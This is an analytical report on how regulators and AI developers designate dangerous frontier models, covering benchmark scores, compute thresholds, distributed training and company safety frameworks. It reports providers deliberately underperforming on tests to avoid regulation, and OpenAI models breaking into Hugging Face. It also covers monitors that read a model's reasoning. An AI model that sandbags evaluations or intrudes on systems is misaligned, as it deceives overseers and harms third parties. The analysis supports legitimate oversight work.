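Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by altering the data and checking whether the ranking of the 33 models changed. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if as many pairs have switched order as have kept it.

- Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and errors of 5 points gave 0.91.
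- Leaving out any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave between 0.80 and 0.88.
- Leaving out 20 randomly chosen models gave 0.98 on average, and leaving out 30 of the 33 still gave 0.81.

With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs changed order. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but a designation rule depends on what happens at the threshold, where models may be close together. Mistral Large is only 0.05 below GPT-4o. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each test shift a model's score by about 0.13, so with the threshold fixed, Mistral Large would have roughly a one-in-three chance of landing above it. The problem is worse near the ceiling. Errors of 5 points shift the score by about 0.26, half the distance between the 90% model and the 95% model.

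The example also contains plain mistakes, which its creators acknowledge in general terms by calling it a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came out near the bottom with −2.66 because it kept running out of its allowance of text before it gave an answer. In a real procedure it would have failed the first step and gone free. The small Llama 2 7B has 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview, which can hardly be right. (Some missing results were filled in by estimation, and this may be one of them.)

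A provider could try to avoid the category by training its model to do badly on certain tests or by running the tests with poor tools. The proposed remedies are a ban on training on the test questions, exact instructions for running the tests, and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if it is much higher than the provider's under the same method. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. This would restrain a company that uses these test results to sell its model, but a company can advertise other benchmarks, and a model just above the threshold needs only a slightly lower score to avoid the category.

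The study also notes that nobody has fully shown what the main component represents, and that the result depends on a changing population of models and tests. It did not assess whether the method is suitable for the legal classification. The most important limit for designation is that the tests measure general ability. A good score in mathematics and programming is some evidence that a model could help with an attack, but none of the four benchmarks tests whether it can plan one. The score is a reasonable measure of the Act's relative standard as long as the tests are up to date, but it cannot identify a model that crosses an absolute danger threshold in one field.

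### Adding safety tests and counting users

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that pairs the capability score with safety benchmarks, which test for particular harms. It does so because a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk, and a model behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

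All general-purpose models would first take the inexpensive capability tests, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a minimum level, or that providers intend for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take detailed tests for specific dangers. Experts would also attack the models by hand, because a fixed set of questions misses dangers its writers did not foresee.

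The state of these tests limits the proposal. Vanschoren considers the tests for cyber skills fairly mature, but he thinks those for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. One survey found 144 safety datasets, but many are narrow, and some use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren wants public money and common standards to speed up test development.

A harder problem is that the proposal calls for a "combination" of the two triggers without settling whether a model must meet both or only one. If a model must both score highly on capability and fail the safety tests, a provider could escape the category by training a powerful model to refuse dangerous requests, which would contradict the Commission's position that safeguards do not undo the classification. If either result is enough, a weak model that produces offensive text could qualify. Many safety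 benchmarks also measure how well a model resists harmful prompts, which depends on its safeguards. Others measure what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards, and only these fit a category that ignores safeguards. With that restriction the proposal is sound, because it would give the Commission direct evidence about the absolute harms that the general score leaves out.

Another approach is to count users. The Joint Research Centre commissioned six reports on classifying models (European Commission, 2025). One concerns reach, which it defines as the number of people who interact directly with a particular model, so someone who only reads an article the model wrote does not count. Companies that offer access to models would report each month how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests, and the regulator would add up the figures. The reporting duty might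 begin at thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, but reach would count towards systemic risk only for models with millions of users.

Suppose three apps use the same model and have 900,000, 700,000 and 600,000 users. The total is 2.2 million, above an imaginary threshold of 2 million. But if 300,000 people use two of the apps, the model has only 1.9 million users. According to the report, such double counting should have a negligible effect. That is probably true for the largest models, but double counting could decide a close case. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers would not be counted.

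Counting users is meant to capture a different kind of harm. A slight political or racial bias in a chatbot's answers matters little in one conversation, but it may shift public opinion when millions of people rely on the same model, even if that model is not advanced. According to the report, such harms are less severe than those from frontier capabilities, since reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they are almost certainly occurring already.

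A category based on reach would no longer designate models by capability, although reach is easier to measure and a regulator could keep the same threshold for years. The same model could enter the category when a popular phone app adopted it and leave when the app switched to a competitor. Some duties would also fit poorly. Protecting the weights from theft does not reduce bias, for example, although evaluations and risk reports could cover bias well enough. Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider reach in individual decisions, and its presumption of 10,000 business users is far below the millions discussed in the report. For dangerous capabilities, user numbers are most useful for deciding which of several similar models to examine first, since one expert attacker with access is enough to cause the harm.

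## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most laws that target a model's capabilities start with its training compute, mainly because a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that companies already make these estimates carefully, because a large run can take tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. A developer can therefore have any strong protection against theft that a rule requires in place by the first day of training.

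Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate. A cloud company can check it from records of chip use without seeing the developer's code or data. It is harder to game than a benchmark score, because a developer using a given training method cannot cut compute without weakening the model. Compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic 2024 rental price, the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million.

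### Estimating the number

For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

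DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

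Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the same totals for both models, taken from their developers' reports.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. According to Rahman, Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips during a 54-day period of training Llama. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed the cluster could have done about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the cluster would have done about 3 × 10^25, which fits a total of 3.8 × 10^25 over a slightly longer run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben,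 Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that providers report both estimates, so that a large gap would prompt questions.

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's training compute, yet it did better on all four benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score. Only Llama, the weaker model, exceeded the European threshold, which is a problem if the threshold is meant to find the most capable models.

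### Compute figures in current laws

Outside the EU, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

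New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute figure, counting rule and revenue limit as California's law. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

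South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, leaves its compute figure to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26.

| Law | Compute figure | Main duties above it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect the weights | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework | January 2026 |
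| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to incidents | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours; large developers also file disclosure statements and pay towards the regulator's costs | January 2027 |

The two state laws describe dangerous capabilities, but not in their definition of a frontier model. The New York text defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through expert-level help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and similar crimes, or escape from human control. Yet the law would cover a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and not one trained with 9 × 10^25 that could do all of these things. Large developers must set their own capability thresholds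 and test their models against them, but only for models already above the compute figure.

A previous New York bill, as published by the State Senate, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the frontier model itself had to have cost more than $100 million in compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million, so dropping the cost test probably brought more models in. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes to California's bill excluded all models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The state's technology department must review the law every year and can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

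### What compute predicts

Training compute is best at predicting how well a language model guesses the next token, which is the task it trains on. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs clearly led to better guesses. But under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula from 2022, ten times as much compute removes only about a third of the error that further training could remove.

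Training compute is a rough guide to a model's average score across many benchmarks, but Erben and colleagues found it unreliable for single tasks. This seriously limits its use for designation, because a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know how capable a model is at that particular skill.

Small improvements can also add up to a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%. A regulator who tracked only success on single steps could be surprised by the jump.

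Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and each stage depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Differences in compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

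### Better methods and later training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) collects examples of small models that beat much larger ones. For instance, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which is 22 times larger. But the smaller model learned from far more text, with published figures of 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The formula therefore gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, only about five times more. This supports Hooker's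 point, though less dramatically than the parameter counts suggest.

Training after the main run makes compute an even weaker guide to capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and similar methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, while its official compute total would hardly change.

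For that reason they recommended counting only the main run. Re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a burden and would make little difference to the total. The EU and the two American states chose to count later training anyway, which looks like a better choice now than it did in 2024. Brundage and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to the main run, so a count that left it out would miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

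### Computing time after release

Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer. One simple way is to have it attempt the same task repeatedly. If a model finds a working exploit in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work well where an attacker can easily check the result, as with software exploits, and less well where checking takes weeks in a laboratory. A model can also spend more time reasoning before it answers.

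The compute a model uses to reason after training doesn't count toward its training compute, and is small by comparison. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, which is 74 billion operations for DeepSeek-V3. A billion tokens of reasoning would take about 7 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/40,000 of the compute used to train the model.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that giving models more computing time to answer could break the whole approach, because a model below a threshold might match one above it. However, performance often levels off as computing time increases, and a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023, probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing time without a lot of new research. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model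 that answers at once but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, since no experiment has established how much training compute can be replaced in this way for dangerous tasks in general.

Counting computing time after release toward the legal total would not solve the problem. Rahman notes that the total computing a model does for users over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of its training compute. The legal total would therefore depend mostly on how popular the model was, and a developer could not know it before training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower training threshold instead. That would catch more of the models that extra computing time can make dangerous, but also many harmless ones.

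### Distillation and reuse

A developer can also save compute by building on a model someone else has trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to stay below a threshold. According to the summary in *Beyond Training*, three of them involve existing models: fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing its components, or enlarging it. In each case, whether the new model crosses the threshold may depend on whether the law counts the compute used to train the old one.

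Distillation raises the same question. Suppose a large model with 400 billion active parameters writes two trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and writing the text takes another 1.6 × 10^24. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is well below the European figure of 10^25. It would exceed that figure only if the regulator also counted the large model's training. Counting that training could bring thousands of small and mostly harmless models into the category.

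Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, unless it is specifically excluded. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that fall just outside it.

### Training across many small sites

Another weakness is that training compute can be hard to detect. Officials can find a very large data centre from its power use or from satellite images, but a developer could split the work among many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. Rahman simulated a developer doing this to stay hidden. In the simulation, each site has computing power equal to at most 16 H100 chips, the connection carries 100 megabits per second, and training lasts no more than two years. The sites train for several steps on their own, send each other compressed summaries of what has changed, and average the results.

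| Training compute | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute that would give an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can cross every existing or proposed threshold. However, the network becomes less efficient as it grows, and small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer trains a smaller one for longer than is efficient. As the last column shows, a developer who spends $3.8 billion gets a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. Hidden training looks affordable for a company at the European threshold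 but hardly attractive at the American one.

These costs are uncertain, especially at the largest scales. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. It also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and that no employee reveals the project. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because the sites need less bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides. Chip registries, limits on unregistered hardware and protection for whistleblowers look more promising.

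At present a developer could evade the rules more easily by not reporting than by using a hidden site, though hidden sites would matter more under a treaty with inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. Cloud companies could supply some evidence. In one test, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the customers were not trying to disguise it.

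### A first filter or the whole test

Heim and Koessler answer most of these criticisms by proposing to use compute only to select models for closer examination, and to use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties.

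Hooker points out that no justification is given in the policies that use 10^25 or 10^26 for choosing that figure over a larger or smaller one, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker would instead use a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models, and an index of several measures rather than compute alone. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them.

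The reply works well for false positives but less well for false negatives, because nobody tests a model that falls below the compute threshold. The EU can partly remedy this by designating smaller models individually. California and New York have no such remedy, and compute determines which models their laws cover. Those laws mostly require publishing and reporting, though, which makes a crude boundary easier to defend.

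A filter also has to leave a manageable number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast implies about 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, of which 81 would be above 10^26 FLOP. Its high forecasts for 2028 are 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 148 above 10^26.

Erben and colleagues therefore advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Rahman cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that is right, GPT-5 would fall below the proposed EU threshold, and it is already below the threshold in California and New York. If the forecast is right, a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 would still have far more than 20 models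 to examine by 2028.

Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on what it is for, as Erben and colleagues point out. They should raise it as the largest training runs grow if they want early sight of new abilities, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model that has a certain ability. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long.

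Training compute is much better suited to giving early warning of dangerous capabilities than to containing them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that the leading models have consistently been those with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. That argument still holds if a small model later catches up, but it means a compute threshold may give warning of a dangerous ability without containing it.

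### What a rule loses without compute

A rule that relied on evaluations instead of training compute could cover a model only after its developer had trained it. By then someone might already have stolen the weights, or the model might have caused harm in internal use. The developer would also no longer know, when planning a training run, whether the model would be covered.

Without training compute as a measure, regulators would lose a check on capability tests that doesn't depend on the testers' skill. A model trained with a lot of compute that does oddly poorly on those tests deserves another look. Regulators can also use compute to spot models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which Erben and colleagues would investigate.

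A threshold based on a company's spending, such as the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would keep the early warning and most of the protection for small firms. A regulator could use it to identify which companies to watch, but not which of their training runs to examine. The threshold would also be harder to apply abroad, where a regulator can sometimes estimate a model's compute from its published size and training data but has no access to the developer's accounts.

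## The capability thresholds that developers set for themselves

California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, and leave those developers to define dangerous capabilities themselves. The leading companies were already doing so. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company policy that pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies.

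METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 cover accountability and policy updates, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

### Three frameworks side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but appears not to have published one by early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1.

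OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table follows the wording of version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains and merged automated research with misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend.

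| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale |
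| New biological and chemical weapons | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse, compared with having only the best AI of 2023 | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself through connected equipment | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: develops working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened real systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
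| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially from historical rates, or does the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |

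How much a model appears to help depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic fixes a baseline date for new weapons but not for known ones. A fixed date stops the threshold from drifting as new models are released. If, hypothetically, each of five successive models made a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before it, none would look alarming next to its predecessor, but the fifth would make success 3.7 times as likely as it was without any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's marginal-risk method, which counts only what a model adds to existing tools, would not capture that total increase.

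The thresholds for automated research depend on the company as well as the model. Each developer compares AI with its own staff or with past progress, so the same model could cross the threshold at a company that uses it heavily but not at one that barely uses it. Anthropic's test of doubled progress measures the rate of progress rather than assessing a single model. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when a company achieves that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to do this.

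### From an early warning to a decision

All three companies start with tests that take few enough resources to repeat while a model is in development. Google DeepMind calls them early-warning evaluations and sets its alerts below the critical level to leave time to prepare. OpenAI runs automated tests in which a certain score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold.

An alert leads to a fuller assessment. OpenAI calls this a "deep dive", and it can include attacks by expert testers or laboratory studies. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that systematically identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and ends with an explicit judgement on whether the risk is acceptable.

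At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating and safeguards based on the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the board. If their case depends largely on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it.

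Google's internal governance bodies make its decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The same complaint applies to the other two companies. Outsiders can criticise a decision but cannot overrule it, and staff changes can affect the quality of the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

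### Shown, or not ruled out

A company can designate a model when tests show that it has a dangerous capability, or when they fail to rule that capability out. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and testers estimate its true score at 52, with a range of 42 to 62. If the rule requires proof of the capability, the company does not designate the model, because most of the range is below 60. It does designate the model if the rule requires ruling the capability out, because the true score could be as high as 62.

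The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. Under the stricter rule, careful testing can free a developer from a designation. If better testing narrowed the margin to 4 points, the range would be 48 to 56 and the company could rule the danger out. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a developer that tests badly is less likely to find any, so it has a reason to test badly. That incentive worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

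Anthropic adopted a form of the stricter rule in October 2024 by requiring an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. The rule's main weakness is that a saturated test can't rule out a dangerous capability, so every later model would need the stronger safeguards until someone built a harder test. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document.

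Under its current wording for automated research, by contrast, Anthropic will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that its conditions hold, so doubt alone is no longer enough for the threshold to count as met.

### Biological designations in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with safeguards from the third of its "AI Safety Levels" (ASL-3). The company could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. In one trial, participants asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon averaged 63% with the model and 25% with only the internet.

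The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Vetted users could get exemptions, outside testers could earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic tightened the security of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this.

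The label did not guarantee that the safeguards worked. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. The company retroactively raised its rating of that risk, though to no higher than "low".

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe biological harm. The rating led OpenAI to use a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, check them for dangerous content with a second model, and act against offending accounts. A month earlier, it had published the safeguards it planned for models approaching the threshold.

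Within two months of each other, both companies took precautions against the same kind of danger without being sure that their models posed it. The precautions were a fairly small burden, because the safeguards mostly affected people who asked about biology and both products still went on sale.

### Cyber designations in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was the company's most restrictive release decision up to then, but its policy had no cyber threshold that could have required it.

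In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls it odd that Anthropic's main threat models still leave out cyberattacks. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. The history of Mythos supports his view. A company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then cannot predict when it will act or compare its decision with a standard.

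OpenAI had a threshold for Critical cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met that threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The notice contains no scores. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

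High capability requires safeguards before release, whereas Critical capability also requires them during development. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also applied monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. This carries an overhead of about 20% in computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. (Other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.)

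On September 1, after more tests resolved its earlier doubt, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating, which is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that both models could take over its hardest simulated company network.

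The 25 days between the two announcements show the value of the "cannot rule out" rule. OpenAI imposed the controls in August, while it was still unsure. If it had waited for a positive finding, staff could have kept using Astra under the old rules for most of that time. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

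### A designation based on expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's stated basis as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

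The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense because a benchmark result measures research that has already happened, so a company that waited for a clear trend would impose its safeguards late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders would need the forecasts to check the decision, and the filing does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects from them.

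METR had access to confidential data when it examined Anthropic's past progress. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

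Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 produces a 76-fold gain and a full doubling produces an 81-fold gain. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to rely on that difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review.

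Readers cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The policy's one firm requirement once this threshold is crossed is that an outside reviewer examine any Risk Report covering such models if the public version leaves out important evidence. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and pursue unusually ambitious security research. The threshold does not by itself require a pause, but Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced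 models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### How the companies rewrote their thresholds

#### Anthropic

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That promise lasted, in substance, until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

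The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience, and says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

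Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation the company says it fears. The argument about rivals is reasonable, but the old promise was most valuable in such a race.

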